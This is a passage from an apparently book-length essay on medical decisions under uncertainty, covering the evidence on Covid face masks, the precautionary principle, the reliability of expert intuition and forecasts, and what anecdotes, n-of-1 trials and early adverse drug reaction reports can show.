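They were less convincing when they compared masks to parachutes. The benefit of a parachute is obvious because falling from an aircraft without one is almost always fatal. Nobody could see the effect of masks in this way, and their own pooled figure suggested it was modest.

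Critics replied that the claim that there was "little to lose" from masks was as untested as their benefit. *Covid-19* (Lazzarino, Steptoe and colleagues, 2020), a letter to the BMJ, warned of important potential side effects. *Urgency and uncertainty* (Martin, Hanna and Dingwall, 2020) pointed out that even health workers struggle to use masks properly and that a badly used mask can spread infection. It also raised the possibility of risk compensation, in which people who feel protected by a mask stop keeping their distance or washing their hands. If that happened, masks could make the epidemic worse. Another reader, in *Re: Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis*, noted that Moscow had also ordered people to wear gloves, and argued that anyone who applied the principle systematically would have to recommend those too.

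Greenhalgh and colleagues had acknowledged the risk of a false sense of security and wanted researchers to test for it urgently. But they doubted that volunteers in a flu trial were a good guide to how people would behave when trying to survive a pandemic.

### What the later evidence showed

Studies have not given much support to the fear of risk compensation. In a trial with about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, researchers promoted masks in some villages and not in others. People kept their distance slightly more often in the villages with mask promotion (29% against 24%). A Thai study of people who had been near someone with Covid also found that those who wore masks were more likely to wash their hands and keep their distance.

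The benefits have been harder to establish. In the Bangladeshi trial, symptomatic infections confirmed by a blood test were about 9% less common in villages where researchers had promoted masks. The effect was modest, but only 42% of people in those villages wore masks properly. In a Danish trial with about 6,000 participants, 1.8% of those advised to wear masks were infected, compared with 2.1% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

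In *Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces* (2024), Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues asked some Norwegian adults to wear masks in public for 14 days and others not to. According to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection*, 9% of the mask group and 12% of the others reported symptoms of a respiratory infection. About 31 people had to wear masks for two weeks to prevent one report of symptoms. But the participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected what they reported. The trial also found no significant effect on Covid. According to Science Norway's *New study: Masks reduce the risk of respiratory infections*, 13.7% of the mask group and 20.7% of the others did not complete the study. That gap is larger than the difference in symptoms, so the result could change if the people who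 dropped out were unusually healthy or unusually ill.

Cochrane's 2023 review pooled nine community trials with 276,917 participants. Illnesses resembling flu or Covid were 5% less common with masks, and the data were compatible with anything from a 16% fall to a 9% rise. In their *Protocol* for a new review, Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues (2025) argue that such figures understate the benefit because most trials measured only whether the wearer became ill. This is a fair criticism, since the main reason for asking people without symptoms to wear masks was to protect others.

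The most recent overview, *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence* (Greenhalgh, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2026), examines 66 systematic reviews of masks. Thirty-seven concluded that masks reduce transmission or that respirators, which fit more closely, work better than medical masks. The other 29 concluded that masks don't work or that the evidence is unclear. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because many reviews reuse the same studies and Greenhalgh is not neutral in this dispute. The reviews drew on about 300 studies, only 26 of them randomised trials, and reviewers often disagreed about the same study. Some rated the Thai study as high quality, and another rated it as poor. The Thai study suggests why the results vary so much. People who wore a mask only part of the time near an infected person were no safer than people who wore none, while those who wore one throughout were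 much less likely to catch Covid.

We still know little about the harms. Cochrane found that the trials rarely measured harms and reported them poorly, and *Understanding and addressing the obstacles to a trial of face masks in schools* made the same criticism in 2026. Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues add that a trial large enough to detect a benefit would be too small to detect a rare harm. Participants mention discomfort more than any other harm.

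Other researchers have since used the precautionary principle against masks. *Risks and benefits of face masks in children* (Kisielinski, Steigleder-Schweiger and colleagues, 2026) cites it to justify giving extra weight to observational evidence of harm, but discounts evidence of benefit partly because it isn't randomised. This fails Steel's test of consistency. It is still fair to ask whether the benefits of masking children outweigh the risks, since Covid was much less dangerous to children than to adults and masks may make it harder for them to understand speech and read faces.

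Greenhalgh and colleagues were right to recommend masks in April 2020, even if the true benefit was only the few per cent that the trials suggest. The epidemic was growing, adults could stop wearing masks at any time, and the most likely harm was discomfort. The principle gave much weaker support to keeping masks on young children for years, because the threat to them was smaller and they had to bear the burdens for longer. It also gave no reason to stop investigating. Greenhalgh and colleagues called for natural experiments, which compare places that happen to adopt different policies, but trials begun that spring might have settled more.

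### On which side the grave harm lies

We can't tell from high stakes alone whether to demand more evidence or less. In the earlier example of a worried parent, a chance of just over 1% that the child would collapse was enough to justify a night in hospital. But if an untested remedy brings a gain of 1 when it is safe and a loss of 100 when it isn't, we should be about 99% sure that it is safe before we use it. One mistake is a hundred times as bad as the other in both cases, but we need to be much surer about the remedy because there the worse mistake is going ahead rather than holding back.

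Oseltamivir for avian flu is like the first case, and so were masks in April 2020. Testosterone for men with prostate cancer is like the second, which is why GRADE allows a strong recommendation against it on weak evidence. A herbal tablet for mild back pain is also like the second if there is some reason to think it damages the liver. Calling a choice "precautionary" doesn't help us tell these cases apart, because both taking the tablet and refusing it can be described as playing safe. We have to ask what would happen to the patient if we were wrong to treat or wrong not to, and whether we could undo it.

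Sometimes acting and not acting could both do grave harm. A pregnant woman with epilepsy may be offered a new drug that nobody has studied in pregnancy. The drug might harm the baby, but so might a severe seizure if she goes without it. Neither minimax nor the precautionary principle helps her much unless there is another option with a milder worst case, such as an older drug whose risks doctors know to be small. If there isn't one, she and her doctor must estimate which harm is more likely, even if all they have to go on is the doctor's judgement and a few case reports.

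## How reliable intuition is

If nobody has studied an epilepsy drug in pregnancy, a pregnant woman who is offered it may have to rely mostly on her doctor's judgement. The reliability of that judgement depends on how the doctor formed it.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who expected to disagree about how reliable intuition is, wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together. Kahneman was known for experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong. As a young man in the Israeli army, he had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure each time that he could tell how well the candidate would do. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain of them. Klein had studied experts who used intuition successfully. When he asked fire commanders how they chose between possible plans, he found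 that they usually thought of only one, pictured carrying it out, and went ahead if they could see nothing wrong with it.

### What a good intuition needs

Kahneman and Klein both accept the economist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation calls up a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. A nurse recognises that a baby is ill much as anyone recognises tiredness in a friend's voice on the phone. On this view, tacit knowledge can develop only if there are regular cues to what is going on or about to happen, and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

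Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some of the signs had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the list, and the researchers turned it into a training course. Careful questioning may therefore turn a hunch that nobody can explain into something other people can learn and check.

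People can develop reliable intuition from imperfect cues. Poker players lose many hands that they played well, but good play wins more often, so they can learn it. Public information doesn't provide such cues for share prices, because if it showed that a share was going to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. Long-range political forecasting seems equally hopeless. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

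People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked if feedback is missing or biased. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), his example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist, who soon finds out whether it rained. One of his wicked cases is an early twentieth-century hospital doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected the patients and his predictions appeared to be right.

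Hogarth and two colleagues later generalized the distinction in an abstract quoted in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019). They separate the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they learned, and call the environment wicked when the two don't match. A doctor who learned to judge coughs in a hospital, where most patients are seriously ill, may overestimate the danger of coughs in a village practice.

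Kahneman and Klein also draw on a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who grouped professions by how well their experts performed. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and poor at others. An auditor, for example, may be excellent at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud.

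Kahneman and Klein think that medicine, on the whole, offers fairly good cues. That is plausible for recognising illness but much less so for judging treatments, because patients often recover anyway and the benefit may be too small for even a talented doctor to notice, as with aspirin after a heart attack. A doctor can therefore be very good at recognising sick children without knowing which of her cough remedies work.

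### Judgement against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions from simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from students' marks to whether prisoners would reoffend. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the experts had.

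*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared predictions by experts and formulas in 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were clearly better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, while the remaining 65 showed no real difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. Experts often give different answers when they see the same case twice. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he worked out a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was copied from. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it weighed the scores the same way every time.

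Formulas do better than clinicians where the cues are weak, because people have trouble noticing a faint pattern and more trouble applying it consistently. The studies include no case of clinicians missing a strong, obvious cue that a formula had found, and Kahneman and Klein don't think the results show that experts are inept.

Someone who has to act without studies usually can't use a formula, because building one takes many similar cases with known outcomes, which would already be close to a study. But they can still be systematic. A parent choosing between three untested remedies could list what matters (cost, known harms, how similar remedies have done) and score each remedy on every item before deciding. Meehl complained that clinicians discussed individual cases without asking how common each outcome was, and anyone can avoid that mistake by roughly estimating the base rate.

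### A gut feeling measured like a test

A few researchers have tested how accurate doctors' hunches are. In *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) analysed the records of 3,890 children who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders with a recent illness. The doctors recorded whether each child seemed seriously ill on ordinary examination and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why.

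The illness seemed mild on examination in 3,369 of the children. Six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about two of these six and 44 of the others. A gut feeling was therefore about 25 times as common among the seriously ill children as among the others (a likelihood ratio of 25.5).

A likelihood ratio of 25.5 is very good for any test, but the starting probability was tiny. Six cases in 3,369 is odds of about 1 to 560, and multiplying by 25.5 gives odds of about 1 to 22. That is a probability of a little over 4%, so a doctor with this gut feeling would be wrong about 22 times out of 23.

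The doctor should still act on her gut feeling. In the earlier example of a worried parent, a risk of about 1% was enough to justify a night in hospital. Van den Bruel and colleagues ask for less than a hospital stay. They want a doctor with a gut feeling to examine the child fully, consult someone more experienced, and carefully tell the parents what to look out for.

The ratio of 25.5 rests on just two children, so the true value could be anywhere from about 8 to 82. Even a ratio of 8 would put the risk at 1.4% when a doctor had a gut feeling. The lack of a gut feeling was much less informative. It lowered the risk only from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the doctors had felt nothing unusual about four of the six children whose infections they missed.

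Apart from a history of convulsions, the most common trigger for a doctor's gut feeling was a parent saying that this illness was different from any the child had had before. This supports the parents who told Shaw and colleagues that they had sensed something wrong and struggled to convince professionals. Some of the doctors' intuition was knowledge they had got from parents. Older doctors had gut feelings less often than younger ones, and theirs were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suspect that experienced doctors had come to include the same signs in their ordinary assessment.

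A larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), was much less encouraging. It followed 8,394 children with coughs and chest infections. Within 30 days, 1.8% of the children the clinician had a gut feeling about went into hospital, compared with 0.7% of the rest. By my calculation, that is a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Once the researchers allowed for signs the clinicians had recorded, such as wheezing, they could not detect that gut feeling added anything.

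These clinicians had a gut feeling about one child in five, while the Flemish doctors had one about roughly one in 70 of the children who seemed mildly ill. Even if a feeling that common had picked out every child who was later admitted to hospital, its likelihood ratio would have been only 5. But the definition doesn't explain everything, because Turnbull and colleagues also looked at gut feelings about children who seemed only mildly ill, and those didn't predict admission either. Their study covered a narrower range of illnesses and used a looser outcome, since many of the admissions were for conditions such as croup or viral wheeze. I would treat a likelihood ratio of 25 as the top of the plausible range, and expect most gut feelings of this kind to have a lower one.

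The English clinicians still acted on their feelings. They prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who gave them a gut feeling and to 26% of the others, and a large gap remained after allowing for how ill each child seemed. A mildly informative hunch is a good reason to examine a child again, but not to prescribe a drug that has side effects and breeds resistant bacteria.

In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a small study of feverish children in an emergency department, a doctor's gut feeling that something was wrong was moderately informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 3. This feeling was less useful from trainees than from senior doctors. The doctors' sense that a child was fine was more informative than their sense of alarm.

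### Experts predicting experiments

The doctors in these studies were diagnosing children. To decide whether to use an untested treatment, we have to predict its effects, and the most direct test of that ability is to ask experts to forecast an experiment's results.

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), the economists DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how well people would perform a deliberately dull task under different incentives. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. They worked under 18 incentives, such as various rates of pay, a donation to charity, or being told how others had done. The academics saw the results for three of the incentives and forecast the other 15.

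The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was off by only about 5% of the typical score. Individual academics were much less accurate. The average was more accurate than 96% of them, because their separate mistakes largely cancelled out. Averaging just five forecasts removed most of the extra error in individual forecasts.

Full professors and highly cited researchers forecast no better than their juniors, although the experts had expected citations to matter. Having published on the topic made no difference either. Academics guessed the size of the effects better than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives, and a ranking is often all a person needs to choose between options. People who did well on one forecast tended to do well on another, especially outside the academic group.

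Forecasts for a real service were worse. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) tested 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists had designed the programmes to get members to exercise more, and impartial judges failed to predict which would work best. Weekly visits rose by between 9% and 27% in 45% of the programmes, but only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after they ended. The best one gave small rewards to people who came back after missing a workout.

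Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the forecasts of 640 behavioural scientists in five projects, including these two, with crude rules such as "nothing works". The experts never clearly beat the rules and often did worse. They also erred in a consistent direction:

| What the experts forecast | Average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
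| Extra gym visits per week from a programme | 2.5 | about 0.17 |
| Extra people vaccinated against flu, per 100 sent text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Extra people, per 100, who did what a "nudge" encouraged | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance that a published psychology finding would hold up when repeated | 54% | 32% |

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as rewording a letter. Scientists with more experience of testing nudges exaggerated their effect a little less, but those who had run more than five trials still overestimated it by 2.2 people per 100. On the psychology findings, the experts would have scored better by giving every study a 50% chance.

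Bowen's comparison is harsher than it needs to be for our purposes. "Nothing works" scored well because most effects were small, but a health service that believed it would not have sent the text messages, which led to two extra vaccinations per 100 people, a good result for a text. The rule is also useless for choosing between programmes. And as Bowen points out, researchers tend to run experiments where the answer isn't obvious, so these questions were unusually hard. Experts would surely do better on easier ones, such as whether a parachute helps.

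The experts' forecasts tended to be too optimistic. In the three rows about programmes and messages, the true effect was less than half of what the experts expected. Someone who hears an expert's enthusiastic guess about an untested programme should discount it heavily before comparing it with the cost.

Specialists in other fields have the same trouble. The 138 cancer researchers in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* overestimated the chance that laboratory findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, teams of social scientists forecast trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction for a year. On average they did no better than simple statistical models or the public's pooled guesses, according to Scimex's *Experts appear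 no better at predicting future social trends*, but specialists in the topic were more accurate.

Experts' hunches about research do have some value, however, particularly when pooled. In one project, 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 published online experiments would hold up when repeated, and the market prices reflected how likely they thought each was to do so. Other researchers then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. Ten of the top 12 held up, against four of the bottom 12. The traders could read the original studies, though, so they had evidence as well as intuition to draw on. In another experiment, people given only a description of a finding guessed correctly 59% of the time whether it would hold up, and learning how strong the original evidence was raised that to 67%.

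### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein agree that good hunches don't feel different from bad ones. They cite a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, and that answer comes as quickly and feels as natural as a right one. The ball actually costs 5 cents, since if it cost 10, the bat alone would cost $1.10. About half the students at the most selective American universities get this wrong, and up to 90% elsewhere, although checking takes a few seconds.

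People tend to feel confident when the pieces of a story fit together, which can happen with very little evidence. If five friends all say that the same herbal tablets cured their backs, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five stories share the same weakness. Back pain usually passes anyway, and perhaps three of the five started taking the tablets because the other two recommended them.

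People also tend to make predictions as extreme as the evidence that prompted them. Most people who are told that a student called Julie could read fluently at four guess that her university marks will be equally exceptional, although early reading only weakly predicts marks fifteen years later. Similarly, a dramatic recovery leads people to expect equally dramatic results from a remedy, when it should shift their expectations only part of the way from the base rate.

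DellaVigna and Pope tested whether confidence predicts accuracy by asking forecasters how many of their answers would be close. Students and online workers who expected to do well did somewhat better. Confidence was a weaker guide to accuracy among the academic experts, whose confidence would normally carry the most weight.

Some experts know their limits. Klein found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to give opinions outside their field. They use standard methods, learn quickly when they are wrong and face consequences for their mistakes, so they have had to find out where their skill ends. We have more reason to trust an expert who sometimes says "I don't know, ask someone else" than one who is always sure.

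Klein also devised the premortem, a way to challenge unearned confidence. Before a team commits to a plan, everyone imagines that the plan has ended in disaster and takes two minutes to write down why. People find more faults when they treat the failure as a fact than when they are asked whether anything might go wrong. A parent could do the same before giving a child an untested remedy.

### Questions to ask about a hunch

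We can learn little from the feeling itself, so we have to look at where it came from. I would start by asking whether the person has seen many cases like this one and found out soon afterwards how each one ended. Having seen 500 patients means little if they never heard from the ones who went elsewhere. I would also ask whether their own actions could have produced the result, as the typhoid doctor's did, or whether most cases would have ended the same way whatever they did.

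It also matters whether the hunch concerns something the person has practised. People move from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones without noticing, and a surgeon who can feel a tumour with her fingers may be just as sure about a diet. A record of someone's past hunches, including the wrong ones, is better evidence than their title or reputation. If there is no record, we can at least ask several people who haven't already discussed the matter and see whether they agree.

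If the answers to these questions favor a hunch, its likelihood ratio can be far above 1. It may then justify acting even when it is probably wrong, as long as the danger is serious and acting has only minor downsides. If the answers are unfavorable, our estimate should stay close to the base rate, however strongly the person feels the hunch.

The doctor advising the pregnant woman with epilepsy may have seen hundreds of patients with seizures and learned within weeks which of them got worse when they stopped their drugs. Her sense of how dangerous this woman's seizures are therefore deserves a lot of weight, but her sense that the new drug is safe for babies deserves very little. Suppose that birth defects affect 3 babies in 100 and the drug doubles that rate. If she had already prescribed it to 20 pregnant women, she would expect about 1.2 affected babies, compared with 0.6 if the drug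 were harmless, and she could easily have seen none in either case.

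## How much an anecdote can show

The doctor can learn little from twenty healthy babies about whether the new epilepsy drug doubles the risk of birth defects, but she has good evidence that it doesn't raise the risk to 20%, because if it did, she would have had only about a 1% chance of seeing no affected baby. What a few cases can show, including a friend's recovery after taking a remedy, depends on how often the same thing would have happened anyway.

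Suppose that 60% of people with some illness recover within a month without an effective remedy, and that 90% would recover with one. One honest report of recovery after taking a remedy then has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, and raises a 10% credence that the remedy works to only 14%, about as much as the friend's story about herbal tablets did. If instead only 1% recovered without an effective remedy and 50% recovered with one, the likelihood ratio would be 50, and the same report would raise that credence from 10% to 85%.

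| Recover anyway | Recover with a working remedy | Likelihood ratio | A credence of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 90% | 3 | 25% |
| 10% | 80% | 8 | 47% |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 85% |

People mostly swap remedies for coughs, colic and back pain, which belong near the top of this table.

### Why people get better anyway

The chance of recovering without help is usually higher than it looks. Many illnesses, such as colds, end on their own. Others come and go, and people tend to try something new when they feel worst. Suppose a man's back pain varies at random from week to week, and he buys some tablets after a week so bad that only one in ten is as bad. Nine times out of ten he will feel better the following week, even if the tablets have no effect. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually extreme measurement to be followed by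 one closer to the average.

He may also feel better because he expects to, which doctors call a placebo response. He may rest more or take a painkiller because he has decided to do something about his back, and then credit the tablets.

Greenberg and Travis M. (2025) add in *When Anecdotes Provide Strong Evidence* that the story may be false or incomplete, and that a remedy which worked for the teller may not work for you. For example, a cousin who swears garlic water cured his ear infection may have had a different kind of infection from yours.

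Seeing many cases doesn't necessarily correct these mistakes. In *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024) asked online volunteers to play a doctor testing a new drug with 40 patients. For each patient, they chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug did nothing. For some volunteers, 80% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug, and for others, 20% did. The volunteers then rated the drug from −100 (makes the disease worse) to 100 (treats it effectively).

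When most patients recovered, the volunteers rated the useless drug as clearly effective. A volunteer who treated half the patients would typically have seen 16 of 20 recover with the drug and 16 of 20 without it, but people seem to give too much weight to recoveries that follow treatment. The volunteers also treated more than half of their patients, so they saw fewer untreated recoveries that might have changed their minds.

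Chow and colleagues explained to some volunteers why trials compare treated patients with untreated ones, and in a second experiment added three practice examples. Across both experiments, the lesson lowered the ratings by only about 7 points on the 200-point scale. They attributed about half of the drop to volunteers leaving more patients untreated. After the lesson, volunteers whose patients mostly recovered still thought the drug worked. A doctor who gives her cough remedy to everyone is in a worse position to judge than these volunteers, because she never sees an untreated cough go away.

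### Stories we hear because they are good

We get a likelihood ratio of 1.5 by assuming that the friend would also have told us if the remedy had failed. If people speak up only when they recover, we will hear only successes whether or not the remedy works, and the ratio falls to 1.

Suppose a company sells its remedy to 10,000 people with the illness from which 60% recover anyway. About 6,000 customers will recover if the remedy is useless, and about 9,000 if it works. Either way, the company can easily find 100 recovered customers to quote on its website, so their testimonials shouldn't change a 10% credence that the remedy works. If a researcher had instead followed the first 100 customers and found that 90 recovered, the likelihood ratio in favor of the remedy would be in the billions.

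Stories of very surprising recoveries become weaker evidence in the same way. If 1% of people recover from an illness anyway, 10,000 customers will include about 100 of these people, enough to fill the same web page. In an online group where 300 people have tried a useless remedy, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them recovered by luck, and that is the story members will pass on. The report would have a likelihood ratio of 50 if it came from a friend we had followed from the start, but as the best story out of 300, its ratio is about 1. Before giving weight to a remarkable recovery, we should ask how many people tried the remedy, and whether we would have heard from this person if it had failed.

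Selective telling affects ordinary products as well as fad diets. In *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments*, de Barra compared Amazon reviews with trials of the same products. Reviewers of Benecol, a chew that lowers cholesterol, reported an average drop of 45 milligrams per decilitre, compared with 14 in trials. Reviewers of the weight-loss pill orlistat lost about 14 kg and trial participants about 7 kg, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Don't believe the hype!* Both the reviews and the trial figures compare people before and after treatment, so placebo responses and regression to the mean should affect them about equally. The most likely reason for the gap is therefore that people with better results are more likely to write reviews, although people who buy pills online may also differ from people who join trials.

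De Barra estimated that selective telling added three to six times as much to these products' reputations as the products' own effects did. It also distorted the comparison between them. In the reviews, Benecol looked 50% better than its rival CholestOff. In trials, their users' cholesterol fell by nearly the same amount, and CholestOff did slightly better relative to a comparison group. Someone choosing between two remedies by reputation can therefore pick the worse one, even if both work.

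### When one case is enough

A child came to a clinic with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The doctor asked for forceps, but the nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blocks the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth. The bead came out easily. This anecdote is enough to show that the mother's kiss freed the bead, even without a control group.

In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) use the case of the stuck bead to work out how large an effect has to be before we can trust it without a trial. They compare the rate of change during treatment with the rate before. If the bead was stuck for two hours, it stayed put for 720 ten-second periods before coming out in one. There were no earlier successes, but the ratio can't be calculated with a zero, so they count half a success instead. The rate ratio is then 1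 divided by 0.5/720, or 1,440. For a birthmark that has not changed in ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment, the ratio is 80.

They suggest that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect if chance alone would produce the result less than 1% of the time. They argue that other differences between treated and untreated patients would have to be implausibly large to produce such a ratio. They admit that the cutoff is not sharp, but it would have kept doctors from relying on the misleading non-randomised studies of hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, which found ratios of only about 2.

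How much an anecdote can show depends heavily on how predictable the illness is. A stuck bead, a cataract or a hernia stays the same or gets worse, so sudden improvement stands out. Asthma, eczema, depression, migraine and surely back pain go up and down, so a doctor's memory of individual patients can easily mislead her about them. How much anecdotes show can also differ between uses of the same drug. The first patients treated with sulphonamides for severe infection after childbirth survived so much more often than earlier patients that the benefit was obvious, but in other conditions it took careful trials to tell whether the drugs helped at all.

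A large ratio also doesn't show how many people a treatment will help, or whether something else would help more. The figure of 1,440 comes from one child. In the only series of cases that Glasziou and colleagues found, the mother's kiss worked for 15 of 19 children. They thought this was enough to recommend it, but noted that people are more likely to report successes than failures. They also describe an operation for severe heartburn that cut the proportion of patients with abnormal test results from 95% to 5%. The operation obviously works, but only a trial can show whether it works better than drugs.

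Someone who hears a friend's story usually can't calculate a rate ratio, but can ask similar questions. Greenberg and Travis M. would take a story seriously if they were confident that it was accurate, if the person had been ill for a long time without ever improving nearly as much, and if the improvement was quick, obvious and lasting. They would also want to know that nothing else had changed and that the person had already tried other treatments without success. Those earlier failures make a placebo response less likely, because the other treatments could have produced one too. Few stories meet all these conditions, and one that does shows only that the treatment worked for one person. That may still be a good reason for someone with the same condition to try the treatment if it isn't dangerous and better-tested ones have failed.

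### Stopping and starting again

A person with a lasting problem can get stronger evidence than a single story gives by stopping the treatment and starting it again. Suppose a woman gets a rash on one day in ten and suspects a drug that, if it is the cause, would bring on the rash every time. If she takes a dose and gets a rash that day, the likelihood ratio is 10. If she does this on three separate occasions and gets a rash each time, the ratio is 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000.

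The multiplication is valid only if nothing else differs between the days with the drug and the days without it. But she knows when she has taken the drug, and for some symptoms that knowledge is enough to spoil the test. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, recruited 60 people who had given up statins, which lower cholesterol, because of intolerable side effects. Most had complained of muscle aches. Each person received 12 bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four held a statin, four held identical dummy tablets and four were empty. Every day the participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone app.

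The average symptom score was 8.0 in the months without tablets, 16.3 on the statin and 15.4 on the dummy. Taking tablets did make participants feel worse, but the dummy produced about 90% of the increase. They seem to have felt ill because they expected to, which doctors call a nocebo effect. The timing of symptoms didn't distinguish the statin from the dummy either. When people stopped taking tablets, their symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50% of occasions with the statin and 60% with the dummy. Aches that go when someone knowingly stops a statin and return when they restart it therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

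These figures are averages, so they don't show that nobody reacts to statins. One participant had extreme symptoms immediately after starting the tablets in two of the statin months, but not in another. The trial also left out people who had suffered dangerous side effects. But a larger trial called StatinWISE also found nearly equal scores on statins and dummy tablets. According to *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, which compares the two designs, StatinWISE enrolled 200 patients and alternated between statin and dummy in two-month periods. Six months after Howard and colleagues' trial, half of the participants were taking statins again after seeing their own results.

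Both studies consisted of many single-patient trials, or n-of-1 trials, in which the patient receives a treatment and a dummy in random order without knowing which is which. Such a trial can turn an anecdote into good evidence about that person. If a patient compared drug and dummy in six pairs of months and had worse symptoms in the drug month every time, the chance of that happening by luck would be only 1 in 64. The method suits lasting conditions and treatments whose effects start and stop quickly. It can't test a cure or a cold remedy, because the patient must still have the same illness when the treatments are switched.

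### First reports of harm

Drug regulators rely on anecdotes more than most scientists do. In *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, Venning (1983) traced how doctors discovered 18 important side effects and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdote.

In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) checked how often such alerts are right by following up first reports of suspected side effects 18 years after four leading medical journals published them in 1963. Of the 52 reports, 47 were anecdotes. In 14 of these the cause was hardly in doubt, for example because the patient collapsed straight after receiving the drug. Another 14 were convincing for other reasons, such as the patient reacting again on taking the drug a second time, or the reaction being predictable from the drug's known effects.

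The remaining 19 reports had no such support, and later evidence confirmed only seven of them. Eight of the other 12 were single cases of rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, which may have been coincidences or extremely rare reactions. The other four concerned common problems, such as hair loss in women taking the contraceptive pill, where coincidences are likely and more anecdotes don't help. In all, 35 of the 47 anecdotes were right, but Venning thought unsupported reports were too unreliable to base regulation on.

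That seems correct for banning a drug, but a doctor who can prescribe an equally good one has reason to switch drugs on a much weaker suspicion. Waiting for confirmation can also take a long time. One of the seven confirmed reports linked the pill to heart attacks. The first confirmation came seven years later, and doctors didn't generally accept the link for 13 years.

Some harms need no confirmation at all. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of case that can settle the matter alone:

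- The drug itself forms the damaged tissue or deposit, as when a kidney stone consists almost entirely of the drug triamterene.
- The injury is in a place or pattern that only the drug explains, such as a mouth ulcer where someone has held an aspirin.
- A laboratory or skin test can reproduce the reaction, as with some allergies that need both a drug and sunlight.
- The patient has an infection from the same microbe that doctors find in the contaminated product.

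A stone made of triamterene is practically impossible in someone who has never taken the drug, so the likelihood ratio is enormous. A stone with only a trace of triamterene is weaker evidence, because it may have formed for other reasons and picked the drug up later. A single case also can't show whether the drug causes stones in one patient in a hundred or one in a million.

Today, reports of possible side effects often go unchecked. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) covers 56 possible side effects that researchers had found by searching databases of reports from doctors and patients. Such searches look for problems that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, and can't show how many people took it without trouble. Loke and colleagues found no later study that confirmed any of the 56. In one case, miscarriage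 with antiviral drugs, a later study found no link to bad birth outcomes. In an earlier review, Loke's team found that nobody had properly investigated 52 of 63 published case reports after almost six years.

### Thalidomide

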